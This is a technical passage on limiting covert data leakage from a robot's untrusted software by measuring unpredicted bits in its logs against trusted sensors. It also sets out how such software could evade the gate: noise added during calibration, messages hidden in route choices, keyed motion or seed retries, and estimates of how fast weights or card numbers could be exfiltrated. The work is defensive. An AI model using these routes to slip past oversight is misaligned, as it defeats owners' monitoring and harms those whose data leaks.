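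The gate then updates its estimate of the usual gap between the two sensors. The robot's sensor read 4 counts higher than the trusted one this time instead of the expected 1, so the gate might move its estimate a tenth of the way toward 4, from 1.0 to 1.3, before predicting the next reading. A compressor would follow the same steps and also write the 3.9 bits to a file, which the gate doesn't have to do because it uses only the number of bits.

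Past logs help when errors persist from one reading to the next, as they do with a worn tyre. If knowing the last error halves the spread of the next one, the gate cuts the average from 3.05 bits a reading to 2.05.

### The noise floor

The saving can't continue forever. Part of each error comes from the prediction and part from random noise in the robot's own sensor. If the prediction typically misses the true value by a, and the sensor adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, the squares add up:

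total spread = √(a² + σ²)

A better predictor reduces a but leaves σ unchanged. With a perfect predictor, a is zero and only the sensor's own noise remains. By the Gaussian formula already used for the wheel, the average code length is then

log2(σ) + 2.05

This is the noise floor. It makes each reading as unpredictable as a choice among 4.13σ equally likely values.

The formula fails when the noise is much smaller than one count. For noise of 0.2 counts, the correct floor is 0.11 bits if the true value lies in the middle of a one-count step, and 1 bit if it lies on the boundary between two steps. The average over all positions is about half a bit.

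The floor on the residual can be high for a camera. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second, with 2 million samples per frame and Gaussian noise of 2 counts in each sample.

| Typical miss of the prediction, counts | Bits a sample | Megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.06 | 363 |
| 8 | 5.09 | 305 |
| 4 | 4.21 | 252 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 213 |
| 1 | 3.21 | 192 |
| 0 | 3.05 | 183 |

The first halving of the prediction error removes almost a full bit per sample, but halving it from 2 counts to 1 removes only a third of a bit. Even a perfect model of the scene would leave 183 megabits a second of camera data unpredicted, or 2 terabytes a day. Software that replaced the noise with encrypted data of the same distribution could fit 115,000 card numbers in a single frame, or send a one-terabyte language model in 12 hours. Sending the same model through the wheel sensor would take more than 800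 years.

The floor also depends on the light. Photons arrive at random, so where this is the main source of noise, a scene four times as bright has twice the noise and needs one more bit per sample. Raising the camera's electronic gain has a similar effect because it amplifies the noise along with the picture. If the robot's software controls the gain, it can raise the floor, so a trusted controller should set the gain, or the gate should at least receive its true value.

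### Noise in real images

Astronomers have measured this limit on real cameras. Pence, Seaman and White (2009), in *Lossless Astronomical Image Compression and the Effects of Noise*, compressed 1,632 images from one night at an observatory in Chile. The compressed size very closely followed each image's background noise. Stars and galaxies had little effect on it because they covered only a few percent of most images. Blank calibration images with no exposure time had the least noise and compressed best, while long exposures of the sky compressed worst.

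The images had 16 bits a pixel. Rice coding, a simple form of predictive coding that uses each pixel to predict the next, reduced them to about 7.6 bits a pixel on average. Pence and colleagues found that this exceeded their estimate of the noise by 1.2 bits a pixel, while a slower method, Hcompress, exceeded it by 0.8 bits.

Their estimate of the noise, log2(σ) + 1.79 bits a pixel, is a quarter of a bit below the Gaussian floor. They calculated how many completely random bits would have the same variance as the noise. But Gaussian noise has more entropy than uniform noise of the same variance, so no lossless code can average that few bits on finely quantized Gaussian noise. Their appendix gives both constants and attributes the difference to a change of coordinates. Relative to the correct floor, Rice coding uses about 0.9 bits a pixel too many, and the other method about 0.5. More than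 half of Rice coding's excess would come from predicting each pixel from a single neighbour, since the neighbour's own noise adds half a bit.

For the example camera, the quarter-bit difference means a budget based on 1.79 bits would be 15 megabits a second too low, and a gate enforcing it would block video with no hidden content.

Sensors of the same type can also differ. In the Chilean camera, images from each of the 16 detector outputs followed a slightly different line. In an infrared camera, some images with the same estimated noise compressed by clearly different amounts, partly because the detectors left faint streaks. A predictor therefore needs separate settings for each sensor and should learn fixed patterns such as streaks from earlier images.

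### A second sensor or a tap on the first

A second trusted sensor measures the same quantity as the robot's sensor but has its own noise. In the wheel example, the 2-count error could come from two equally good sensors with noise of 1.41 counts each, since 1.41² + 1.41² is about 4, the square of 2. Even with a perfect trusted sensor, the noise in the robot's sensor would remain, and the residual would fall only from 3.05 bits a reading to 2.55, or 255 bits a second.

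A trusted tap avoids this limit. It is a device on the wire between the robot's sensor and its computer that copies each reading, including the noise. If the gate requires the log to match the copy, the raw readings add nothing to the residual. For the example camera, a tap would reduce the residual from 183 megabits a second to zero. If the software processes the images before logging them, the gate can rerun the processing on the tapped data. The tapped readings also show sensor faults that a reconstructed log would hide.

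In return, a tap requires the owner to trust the robot's own sensor, including any small processor inside it, because the gate will count zero bits for whatever that sensor produces. A compromised camera could write a message into the lowest bit of each sample, and the tap would copy that message into the trusted record. With a second sensor, the code length still counts everything the robot sends, even if the robot's own sensor is entirely false.

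The robot's software may also choose which readings to log. If it sends any one of a camera's 30 frames each second, its choice can carry log2(30), or about 4.9, bits a second, even though every frame sent matches the tap. A fixed rule for choosing frames removes those bits. The tap also has to handle the full raw rate, which for this camera is 480 megabits a second at 8 bits a sample.

### Viewpoint, clocks and hidden objects

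A second camera can't occupy the same position as the first. Suppose the two are 10 centimetres apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The position of an object 2 metres away then differs by 50 pixels between the two images. To predict the robot's image, the gate has to estimate the distance to every surface, and an error of 2 centimetres shifts this object's predicted position by half a pixel.

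That shift changes nothing on a blank wall, but at an edge where the brightness changes by 40 counts a pixel, the prediction misses by 20 counts and the sample takes 6.4 bits instead of 3.05. If a tenth of the image consisted of such edges, the camera's residual would rise from 183 megabits a second to about 203. Shiny surfaces are even harder to predict, because their brightness changes with the viewing angle.

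Clock differences cause similar errors when something moves. If the robot turns at 57 degrees a second, objects near the centre of the picture move 1,000 pixels a second, so an offset of one millisecond shifts the image by one pixel. Wheel readings are less sensitive to clock offsets. If the wheel accelerates by 400 counts a second, an offset of 5 milliseconds produces an error of 2 counts. The gate can learn a constant offset and correct it. If the offset varies unpredictably by about 5 milliseconds either way, the variance of the error doubles and each reading needs another half a bit while the wheel accelerates.

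When a surface is occluded, the trusted camera provides no data about it, so the predictor has to use earlier frames and neighbouring pixels. If 5% of the samples were hidden from the trusted camera and took 5 bits each, and the rest stayed at the noise floor, the camera's total would be about 189 megabits a second. The noise floor still accounts for most of the residual in these examples.

### Why subtracting the prediction can waste bits

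So far, the gate has subtracted a prediction from each reading and counted bits for the difference. It can often do better by using everything in the trusted record to decide how likely each difference is. If f(Y) is the prediction calculated from the trusted record Y, then

H(X|Y) ≤ H(X − f(Y))

Someone who knows Y also knows f(Y), so subtracting f(Y) from X doesn't change their uncertainty, and H(X|Y) = H(X − f(Y)|Y). Without Y, uncertainty about the residual X − f(Y) can only stay the same or increase, so H(X|Y) ≤ H(X − f(Y)).

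Suppose the wheel stands still half the time, and its sensor matches the trusted one exactly whenever the wheel is still. While the wheel moves, the error has the usual spread of 2 counts. A gate that uses the trusted record to determine whether the wheel is moving counts zero bits for each reading at rest and 3.05 bits for each reading in motion, or 1.5 on average. A gate that uses one distribution for all the differences needs 2.1 bits on average, because it doesn't separate readings taken at rest from those taken in motion.

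In *Generalized Difference Coder*, Brand, Seiler and Kaup (2021) derive the same inequality for video, where the prediction is a whole frame. They show that the number of wasted bits equals the mutual information between the prediction and the difference, so subtraction wastes nothing only if the prediction carries no information about the size or direction of the difference. *Learned Scalable Video Coding For Humans and Machines* (2023) extends the result to lossy compression at any permitted level of error. This covers a gate that sends a coarser log.

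Conditional coders don't always achieve this advantage in practice. When the prediction is perfect, a difference coder subtracts it, gets zero everywhere and sends nothing. A conditional coder passes the prediction through a neural network, which may lose fine detail that the coder must then send extra bits to restore. Brand and colleagues call this an information bottleneck. Their design in the 2021 paper replaces subtraction with a small network and avoids most of the problem. On average, it used 27.8% fewer bits than a difference coder, with less than 7% more computation.

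Brand, Seiler and Kaup (2023), in *Conditional Residual Coding*, measured how the bottleneck depends on how good the prediction is, using 100 pairs of frames from each of 13 types of video. When the prediction was off by about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255, nearly all the conditional coders saved more than half the bits that difference coding needed. When it was off by about 6, one of the smaller networks saved nothing, while a larger one still saved about 35%. With even better predictions, the larger network's saving also shrank quickly.

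A gate with a good model of the scene would be in this difficult range, because with 2 counts of noise, even a perfect prediction misses by 2 counts. The percentages come from lossy video and won't carry over directly to exact logs, but the loss of detail in the network would affect both.

The 2023 paper solves this by subtracting the prediction first and then encoding the difference with the prediction still available. In theory the subtraction adds no bits, by the first step of the proof. In the experiments this method beat plain difference coding at every prediction quality, even with the smallest network. That network needed 62,400 multiplications and additions a pixel for encoding, compared with 49,000 for difference coding. The plain conditional coder needed 195,800 to avoid strong bottlenecks. For the example camera, the smallest network would need about 4 trillion operations a second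 and the plain conditional coder about 12 trillion.

*On the Rate-Distortion-Complexity Trade-offs of Neural Video Coding* (2024) notes that encoding the frame itself, given the prediction, is more efficient than encoding the residual when objects are hidden or the estimated motion is unreliable. The prediction is then badly wrong, and subtracting it adds irrelevant detail for the network to remove. One remedy the paper describes is to multiply the prediction at each pixel by a number between 0 and 1 before subtracting it, so that the prediction has little or no effect where it is useless.

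### What learned compressors achieve

The best available evidence on predicting images without a trusted record comes from lossless compression. Ali (2026), in *FMT*, tested a family of compressors that predict each pixel from neighbours the decoder already has. In most versions, a neural network assigns a probability to each possible prediction error. If those probabilities are poor, the file is larger, but the decoder still recovers every pixel exactly.

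The table gives results for 24 standard photographs with 8 bits for each colour value. The networks were adapted to each photo, and the file sizes include the bits needed to store those changes.

| Method | Bits a value | Time to decode one photo |
|---|---|---|
| HTJ2K, an established format | 3.51 | 0.55 ms |
| FMT without a network | 3.19 | 0.45 ms |
| JPEG XL, a strong established format | 2.89 | 10.7 ms, on an ordinary processor |
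| FMT, small network | 2.82 | 7.5 ms |
| FMT, large network | 2.59 | 53.5 ms |
| CALLIC, another learned compressor | 2.54 | 1.7 s |
| HPAC-FT, another learned compressor | 2.52 | 0.94 s |

The times for CALLIC and HPAC-FT are their developers' own, and the others are Ali's measurements.

Moving from simple rules to a large network saves 0.6 bits per value, but even larger networks save little more. FMT's largest network gave the same 2.59 bits as the one in the table. On two other sets of photos, a compressor based on a large language model made files 5.5% and 10% smaller than FMT's largest network did, so the best FMT results were still above the floor. The language-model compressor took 140 to 500 seconds per image.

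These results don't separate noise from detail that a better predictor could explain. If all of the remaining 2.59 bits were Gaussian noise, that noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 counts. The true noise must be lower than that on average, but Ali's tests can't show by how much.

A gate could run such a network faster than the decoding times suggest. A decoder has to wait for some pixels before it can predict others, and Ali attributes much of the delay in learned compressors to this waiting. One such compressor, FNLIC, takes 13 milliseconds of network calculation per photo according to its developers, but took half a second to decode one in Ali's test. The gate already has the complete image, so it can calculate all the probabilities at once, and it doesn't need to produce a compressed file.

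The calculation can still take a lot of computing power. FMT's networks need between 2,600 and 1.9 million multiply-and-add steps for each value, or between 160 billion and 110 trillion a second for the example camera. The small network in the table decoded about 500 million values a second at full load on one high-end graphics card, eight times the camera's rate. The large one decoded 21 million, so the camera would need three cards.

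A live gate also could not adapt the network to each image, because this takes the large network several seconds per photo. Without adaptation, the large network needs 2.78 bits per value instead of 2.59. Ali reports that adaptation saves at least 3.7% on these photos, so the small network would need at least 2.93 bits without it. For the example camera, the large network would therefore save at least 0.15 bits per value, or 9 megabits per second, but it would need three graphics cards instead of one. Ali tested only 8-bit photographs, and 10- to 16-bit raw camera data would need newly trained networks.

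Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, suits the same approach. In *LiZIP*, Shibu, Karim and Zito (2026) use a small neural network to predict each point's coordinates from nearby points, and encode only the errors. They report better compression than existing methods in a range of environments. Their method is only "near-lossless" because it rounds coordinates slightly. If a gate counts bits for the rounded coordinates but releases the exact ones, the software can hide data in the uncounted digits.

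The number of digits in a lidar log strongly affects the floor on its compressed size. Suppose the distance to each point has noise of 2 centimetres. If the log records millimetres, the noise spans 20 counts and the floor is 6.4 bits a point. If it records whole centimetres, the noise spans 2 counts and the floor is 3.05 bits a point. At 300,000 points a second, those floors are 1.9 and 0.9 megabits a second. Pence and colleagues describe an extreme case of the mistake of recording too many digits in astronomy, where people stretch an image's values across the full 32-bit range and make it almost impossible to compress.

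Less evidence is available for motion sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. *Lossless Compression* (2025) proposes a benchmark that rates models of time series by how well they compress data, and argues that no systematic benchmark of this kind existed before. The noise formula gives a rough figure instead. A sensor with six channels, 200 readings a second on each and noise of 10 counts has a floor of 5.4 bits a reading, or about 6,400 bits a second. A second motion sensor bolted to the same frame would measure the same movements with different noise.

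### Which log fields shrink most

The table ranks common fields by the share of their raw bits that remains after prediction. The sensor figures assume accurate predictions and the noise levels in the examples above. The temperature figure assumes noise of a fifth of a count and one reading every five minutes.

| Field | Raw bits a value | Unpredicted bits a value | Unpredicted bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
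| Any raw reading with a trusted tap | any | 0 | 0 |
| Replayed result, suitably rounded | 16 | thousandths | under 1 at 100 values a second |
| Slowly changing temperature | 16 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Wheel speed with a second sensor | 12 | 3.05 | 305 |
| Motion sensor, six channels | 16 | 5.4 | 6,400 |
| Camera | 8 | 3.05 | 183 million |
| Lidar, in millimetres | 16 | 6.4 | 1.9 million |
| Encrypted or random data without the key or seed | any | all | the full raw rate |

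The order is different for total volume. A wheel reading and a camera sample each have 3.05 unpredicted bits, but the camera produces 600,000 times as many values. In a robot with all of these sensors, the camera would account for about 99% of the residual, and even the best predictor for any other field would barely change the total.

The owner should therefore start with the camera, either tapping it or keeping its images on site, and then do the same for the lidar. Four wheel sensors and a motion sensor would still leave about 7,700 unpredicted bits a second. That is 83 megabytes a day, which is slow for stealing a large model but enough to carry 145 card numbers a second.

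## Estimating the residual from recorded data

The figure of 3.05 bits for a wheel reading comes from assuming Gaussian errors with a spread of 2 counts. In practice, the owner would have to estimate the residual from recordings, which are limited in number, correlated in time and perhaps produced by software the owner doesn't trust. The owner needs a method that overestimates the residual rather than underestimates it, because a high estimate only makes the limit looser than necessary, while a low one gives a limit the software can exceed.

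### A procedure

1. List everything that leaves the robot, including timestamps, the order and length of fields, and whether a field appears at all. Anything missing from the list counts as zero bits, and no later step corrects that.
2. Fit the predictor on one set of trusted runs, then fix it.
3. Compute the code length of every log in a later set of trusted runs.
4. Average the code lengths separately for each situation, such as idle, driving and fault. The trusted record should decide which situation applies, as the vibration sensor did for rough floors.
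5. Add up the fields with the chain rule, predicting each one from the trusted record and the fields already counted.
6. Add a margin in case the recorded runs happened to be unusually easy to predict.

For the fifth step, suppose the errors of two wheels have a correlation of 0.6. The first wheel's error takes 3.05 bits per reading. Knowing it narrows the spread of the second wheel's error by a fifth, so the second takes 2.73 bits, and the pair takes 5.8 bits instead of 6.1. An owner who misses the correlation would report 6.1 bits, which is still a valid limit.

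### Why average code length errs upward

If logs follow the true probabilities p and the gate uses a fixed predictor q, then

average code length = H(X|Y) + D(p‖q)

The last term is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Cachin used to measure near-perfect hiding. It is never negative. If the wheel predictor assumes a spread of 3 counts instead of 2, the average is 3.23 bits. If it assumes 1.5 counts, the average is 3.19 bits. Both mistakes raise the estimate above the true 3.05 bits.

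*Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) calls this excess "regret" and studies it in a similar setup, with a batch of training sequences and a separate test sequence. The test data must be separate because a predictor that had memorised the test logs could give each of them a code length near zero, and the average would then be no guide to code lengths for future logs.

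### Histograms err downward

The most obvious way to estimate entropy is to count how often each value appears and treat those frequencies as the probabilities. This amounts to fitting a predictor to some readings and then scoring it on the same readings.

Two tosses of a fair coin show what goes wrong. Half the time the tosses agree, and the histogram gives an entropy of 0 bits. Otherwise they differ, and it gives 1 bit. The average estimate is half a bit, although the true entropy is 1. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that histogram estimates are never too high on average, and that for large samples the shortfall is about

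(K − 1) / 2N

where K is the number of possible values and N the number of samples. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back. Since the number of possible values is often unknown, the version in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) counts only the values that appeared. If 100 wheel errors take 11 different values, the correction is 10/200 = 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits. The histogram estimate is about 0.09 bits too low on average in this case, so the correction removes most of the bias.

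Conditional entropy is much harder to estimate this way, because it needs a separate histogram for each value of the trusted record. The trusted wheel sensor has 4,096 possible values. If the owner has 8,192 readings, two for each trusted value, the two readings match about 14% of the time, and the histograms give an average of 0.86 bits. The Miller–Madow correction raises this to 1.17, still far below 3.05. With only one reading for each trusted value, both estimates are zero, which would wrongly mean that the trusted sensor predicts every reading exactly.

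Other corrections can fail less obviously. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared several of them on mutual information in neural networks, where underestimating conditional entropy means overestimating mutual information. When the samples contained few repeated values, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 3.7 bits and produced estimates as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. With almost no repeats, three other corrections gave plausible-looking estimates within 0.07 bits of the maximum possible value, as did the uncorrected histogram.

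According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014), a histogram is reliable in general only when the samples far outnumber the possible values. One second of wheel readings has 2^1200 possible values, so nobody will ever have enough samples. A predictor avoids the problem by assuming some structure, such as a Gaussian error around the trusted reading. If the assumption is wrong, the code length on later runs goes up.

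### Nearest-neighbour estimates

In *Estimating Mutual Information*, Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger avoid histograms by measuring the distance from each sample to its nearest neighbours. Short distances mean samples are dense there, and the method converts these densities into an estimate of mutual information. It assumes that the samples are independent and that the density is constant in the small region around each one.

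The second assumption fails when two sensors agree closely. If their readings are plotted against each other, the points lie along a thin line, and most of the region around each point is empty. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) proves that the number of samples the method needs then grows exponentially with the true mutual information. For two quantities, the method's estimate can't be much larger than the logarithm of the number of samples, or about 20 bits for a million samples. Two camera images of the same aisle can share far more than that. This error is safe because underestimating what the trusted record explains makes the residual look too large, but the method's other errors could make it look too small.

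Robot data also break the method's assumptions. Successive readings are rarely independent, and a 12-bit sensor repeats many values exactly. Kraskov and colleagues warn that these repeated values make the method give wrong results unless the user first adds a tiny amount of random noise.

Even with newer methods, the best choice of estimator still depends on the data. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared three classes of estimator in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* and found that each could systematically beat the others on some data.

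### What samples can't certify

An owner might also want to prove that the residual is at least 305 bits a second, to show that looking for a better predictor would waste money. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that such a proof is infeasible without assumptions about how the data arise.

Their theorem concerns any method that looks at how often samples repeat and reports a lower limit on entropy that is reliable for every possible distribution. With N samples, the limit will almost never exceed

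ln(2kN²) nats

where a larger k makes exceptions rarer. For a million samples and k = 100, this is 47.5 bits. To certify 305 bits for a one-second log, the owner would need about 6 × 10^44 such logs.

The proof compares two sources that look the same. Suppose the owner records a million one-second logs and no two are alike. They might come from a source with 305 bits of entropy, or from a program that picks at random from a fixed list of 200 trillion logs and has only 47.5 bits. A million picks from that list would include a repeat only about once in 400 attempts, so the owner can't rule the program out.

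Estimates of mutual information have a similar limit. McAllester and Stratos prove that a lower bound estimated from N samples with 99% confidence can rarely exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is 47 bits for a million samples. An owner therefore can't certify that the trusted record explains thousands of bits of each camera image.

To limit hidden content, the owner needs only an upper limit on entropy, and the average code length of any predictor provides one. The owner doesn't have to show that no better predictor exists. A lower limit is unsurprisingly difficult to establish, since McAllester and Stratos remark that it would amount to proof that even a superintelligent model couldn't predict the data better.

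They also used code lengths to estimate mutual information, by subtracting the average code length of one variable when the other is known from its average code length when the other is unknown. On artificial data with a true value of 106.3 nats, this gave 104.2 nats, even when they deliberately used the wrong type of distribution. Six estimators based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62 nats.

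The difference between two upper limits isn't a limit in either direction. When McAllester and Stratos shuffled pairs of related news articles so they no longer matched, the estimate came out at −2.4 bits. The owner can still use shuffling to check the robot's predictor. If each log is paired with a trusted record from some other time, the code length should rise sharply. If it doesn't, the predictor is making little use of the trusted record.

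### The confidence limit

The average code length over a finite set of readings can be too low by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this for independent quantities that stay within a fixed range. Code length has no such range by default, and a single wheel glitch took about 180,000 bits to encode under the pure Gaussian predictor.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, had the same difficulty with language models. Their remedy was the one that made glitches affordable under a bit budget, a mixture of the predictor and a uniform distribution:

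q′(x) = (1 − α) q(x) + α/V

Here V is the number of possible values and α is a small weight. For a 12-bit reading, V is 4,096. With α = 1/256, every value has a probability of at least 1/(256 × 4,096), or 2^−20, so no reading takes more than 20 bits. The mixing adds at most 0.006 bits to any reading.

If F is the largest possible code length and δ is the risk the owner will accept, the margin is

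F √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

With F = 20 bits, a million independent readings and a risk of one in a million, this comes to

20 × √(13.8 / 2,000,000) = 0.053 bits

The wheel's limit rises from 305 to about 310 bits a second. This margin is generous because Hoeffding's inequality also holds for distributions in which a few readings take the full 20 bits. If the errors are Gaussian, the average of a million code lengths varies by only about 0.001 bits.

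The formula applies only if the owner fixed the predictor before seeing the test runs. If the owner tries 1,024 predictors on those runs and keeps the best, ln(1/δ) must increase by ln(1,024), and the margin becomes 0.064 bits.

Fitting and testing on the same runs requires a much larger margin, because the margin must cover every predictor the fitting could have produced. For a predictor that compresses to a megabyte, the margin would be 33 bits a reading, nearly three times the size of the raw reading. Lotfi and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-2, an early language model. For the standard version, the limit they could prove from training data was 70.8 bits per token, while random guessing takes 15.6. The model needed 4.35 on new text.

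### Correlated readings

A million wheel readings take less than three hours to collect, and they aren't a million independent samples. Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, gives a short proof of the version that applies when each state depends on the one before. The formula stays the same, except that an effective number of readings replaces N:

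N(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the influence of the process's past states fades. In the simplest case, the process repeats its last state with probability λ and otherwise draws a new one at random. If λ is 0.98, the wheel's errors are redrawn about every half second, and a million readings give only as much precision as 10,000 independent ones. The margin grows tenfold to 0.53 bits, which makes the limit about 358 bits a second.

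With fewer effective readings, the owner can lower the final limit slightly by giving the uniform distribution more weight in the mixture. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives an approximate formula for the best weight, which gives about 1/380 for a million readings and about 1/39 for 10,000. A weight of 1/39 lowers the maximum code length to 17.3 bits and the final limit by 0.04 bits a reading.

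Kachaiev explains that the factor (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) can't be improved in general, and that any upper limit on λ can be used in place of its exact value. Such a limit is hard to find because a recording can't show a correlation that lasts longer than the recording. If the type of floor under the robot changes about once an hour, the same formula makes a full day of 8.6 million readings equivalent to about 12 independent ones. The margin is then 15 bits, which is more than the 12 bits in a raw reading. This is a strong reason to report smooth and rough floors separately, so that the floor doesn't vary within each average.

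*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that doesn't require the readings to be independent. A million readings would give the same 0.053-bit margin, however strongly they were correlated. But the limit covers only the contexts that occurred. It bounds the average code length if the robot went through exactly the same situations with fresh noise, so a recording made on smooth floors can't be used to bound the code length on rough ones.

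The 2023 paper treated each whole document as one sample, which is a more cautious method. An owner could likewise treat each run of the robot as one sample, but with 200 runs the margin would be 3.7 bits per reading.

### Rare events

Most of the uncertainty comes from rare events. McAllester and Stratos point out that an event with a probability of 1/N has at least a one in four chance of not appearing in N samples. For large N, the chance is about 37%. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) finds that the average error of an alternative to the histogram depends entirely on the probability of values that haven't yet appeared.

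A recording can miss rare messages that account for most of the residual. If a robot sends a 1,000-bit error dump once in every 100 logs on average, the true residual is 10.1 bits a log, almost all of it from the dumps. An owner who recorded 100 logs would have a 37% chance of seeing no dump, and would then measure about 0.01 bits a log.

Hoeffding's margin allows for this as long as F is at least the size of the largest log the robot can send. A dump takes 1,007 bits, so the margin is 265 bits for 100 logs. It falls to 2.6 bits for a million logs, which take almost two years to collect at one log a minute.

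Causing the rare events on purpose is quicker. An owner could push the robot into padded shelves, unplug a sensor or trigger an error dump, and report the results separately. In the example below, the code length during collisions is assumed, and λ is again 0.98. The limit in each row has a one-in-a-million chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the three is too low is at most three in a million.

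| Situation | Wheel readings | Effective readings | Average, bits | Margin, bits | Limit, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Driving | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 3.05 | 0.53 | 3.58 |
| Staged collisions | 20,000 | 200 | 8 | 3.7 | 11.7 |

The limit for collisions is so close to the raw 12 bits that the owner might as well count those readings at full size. Staged faults also leave out any faults that nobody anticipated.

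### Where honest runs come from

The procedure calls for trusted runs, but the owner may never have trusted the software, which could add noise during calibration. If it widened the wheel's errors from 2 counts to 4, the owner would measure 4.05 bits a reading instead of 3.05 and allow an extra 100 bits a second from then on. A budget based on this figure would still hold, but it would be larger than necessary.

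The software could smooth its readings during calibration and send noisier ones later, which would make the measured average too low. A gate that enforced this average would block the noisier logs, but without a gate the average would not limit what the software could send.

Studying the logs won't reveal whether the readings are genuine, since encrypted data can pass for sensor noise. To trust the logs, the owner has to control the equipment that records them. For raw readings, the owner could disconnect the robot's computer and record directly from the sensors with a trusted one while someone pushes the robot along its usual routes. This keeps the suspect software out of the measurement, but it still assumes that the sensors can be trusted, and it leaves out any vibration or electrical noise from the robot's motors. The recording would include that noise if a trusted computer drove the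 robot with simple software.

Using recordings from a second robot of the same model is less convincing. If the manufacturer's software is compromised, both robots probably run the compromised version. Sensor noise can also differ from one robot to the other.

As a separate check, the owner can point the camera at an evenly lit wall, or turn the wheel at a constant speed on a test stand, and compare the spread of the readings with the noise expected from the sensor's design. If the expected spread is 2 counts and the measured spread is 4, the owner should find out why before setting a budget.

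## Whether the trusted record is independent of the hidden content

Suppose the owner has reduced the residual to zero. Taps copy every sensor reading, replay reproduces every computed output, and the gate releases only logs that match the trusted record exactly. The software can still leak data because it drives the robot. At a junction where both aisles lead to the same shelf, it can turn left to send a secret 0 and right to send a secret 1. The trusted sensors record the turn, so the log matches the trusted record and the receiver can read the bit from it.

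The limit fails here because its proof assumed that the trusted record tells nobody anything about the message. Without that assumption, someone who has both the log and the record learns

I(M;X,Y) = I(M;Y) + I(M;X|Y)

The residual limits only the second term, I(M;X|Y). At the junction, that term is zero and I(M;Y) is 1 bit. A receiver who has only the log can learn at most the sum of the two, and can learn that much if the log repeats the relevant part of the record.

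A record can be accurate and still contain the hidden message. Rinberg and colleagues suggest protecting their records with cryptographic hashes, which would reveal any later change to a request or an answer but wouldn't remove a message that was there from the start. More detailed trusted sensors can make the problem harder to notice, because they record more of what the robot chose to do, which makes the residual smaller.

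### Movements that the trusted sensors record

Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries a day and can choose freely among 8 equally good routes for each one. Each choice can carry log2(8) = 3 bits, or 300 bits a day in total. If the trusted sensors record the route, none of those bits appear in the residual.

Sending a reconstructed log doesn't help, because the gate's prediction of the wheel speed is a measurement of how fast the software drove the wheel. A position taken from trusted sensors also reveals the route. The gate would have to omit the route, for example by reporting only the day's completed deliveries at a fixed time. Even then, someone watching the robot through a window could see the route without the log.

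Statistics on the routes may show nothing unusual. Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness*, study a machine that picks its actions partly at random, with fixed probabilities for each situation. In their method, the message determines how the random choices turn out, and the sender and receiver share a stream of random numbers. Every action keeps its prescribed probability whatever the message is, yet the receiver's chance of misreading the message tends to zero as the sequence of actions gets longer. They propose using the method to mark control software so that its developers can prove they own it.

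The simplest case is a robot that turns left when a message bit equals a key bit, and right otherwise. If the key bits are random, half the turns are left whatever the message is, so I(M;Y), the mutual information between the message M and the turns Y, is zero. A receiver with the key K still learns 1 bit from every turn. The owner therefore needs I(M;Y|K) to be zero, and can't establish this by checking whether the robot's turns correlate with its stored passwords.

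Small movements can also carry messages. In *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel* (2026), Chang, Amir and colleagues had four small wheeled robots each add one of four faint noise patterns, generated from a secret key, to their movements. A motion-capture system tracked the robots, and a decoder with the key recovered all four 2-bit messages within 10 seconds in each of 20 runs, a rate of 0.2 bits a second per robot. The experiment measured what an observer could read from the motion rather than from a log's residual, but a detailed log of wheel speeds would probably contain the same patterns. A second wheel sensor would record them too, so the gate would count them as zero bits.

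Chang and colleagues found that the messages had no detectable effect on the robots' performance in three of four simulated tasks. In the fourth, a football game, the scoring rate fell from 100% to 90%, but noise that carried no message lowered it to 88%. They acknowledge that someone with recordings of the robot's normal motion could detect the patterns from the extra energy in one frequency band.

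A sender generally has to give up some performance to signal faster, a trade-off that *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) analyses. A sender with eight equivalent routes can signal through its choice of route without losing any performance. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives a method with guarantees on both performance and the amount of information sent. The paper suggests that an agent could do its usual task while an ally read a message from its path, which would let the agent deny having communicated.

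### Replay inputs that the robot influenced

Replay needs the inputs that the program received, and the easiest way to get them is from a recording made on the robot. Crandall and colleagues work out what happens if this recording, L, contains part of the secret, A. If their replays indicate that the visible output B leaks at most ε bits, the actual limit is

I(B;A) ≤ ε + I(L;D) + I(L;A)

The last term is the information that the recording contains about the secret, and the replays can't detect it. D is the system's specified behaviour. The term I(L;D) arises when the recording includes events that the replay could have computed on its own, and the researchers consider this harmless.

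The identity for M, X and Y gives a slightly better limit. With the recording as the trusted record,

I(B;A) ≤ I(L;A) + H(B|L)

If no recording allows more than 2^ε different outputs, H(B|L) is at most ε, and the term I(L;D) isn't needed.

Software can make I(L;A) large without falsifying anything, as the Trojan did when it used a secret bit to decide which disk data to request. Similarly, Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might restart a computation until it draws a favourable random seed. With 1,024 attempts, the choice of seed can carry up to 10 bits. Replaying the computation with that seed reproduces the output exactly, so there is no mismatch to detect. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require both a trusted source of seeds and a limit on retries that an auditor can check.

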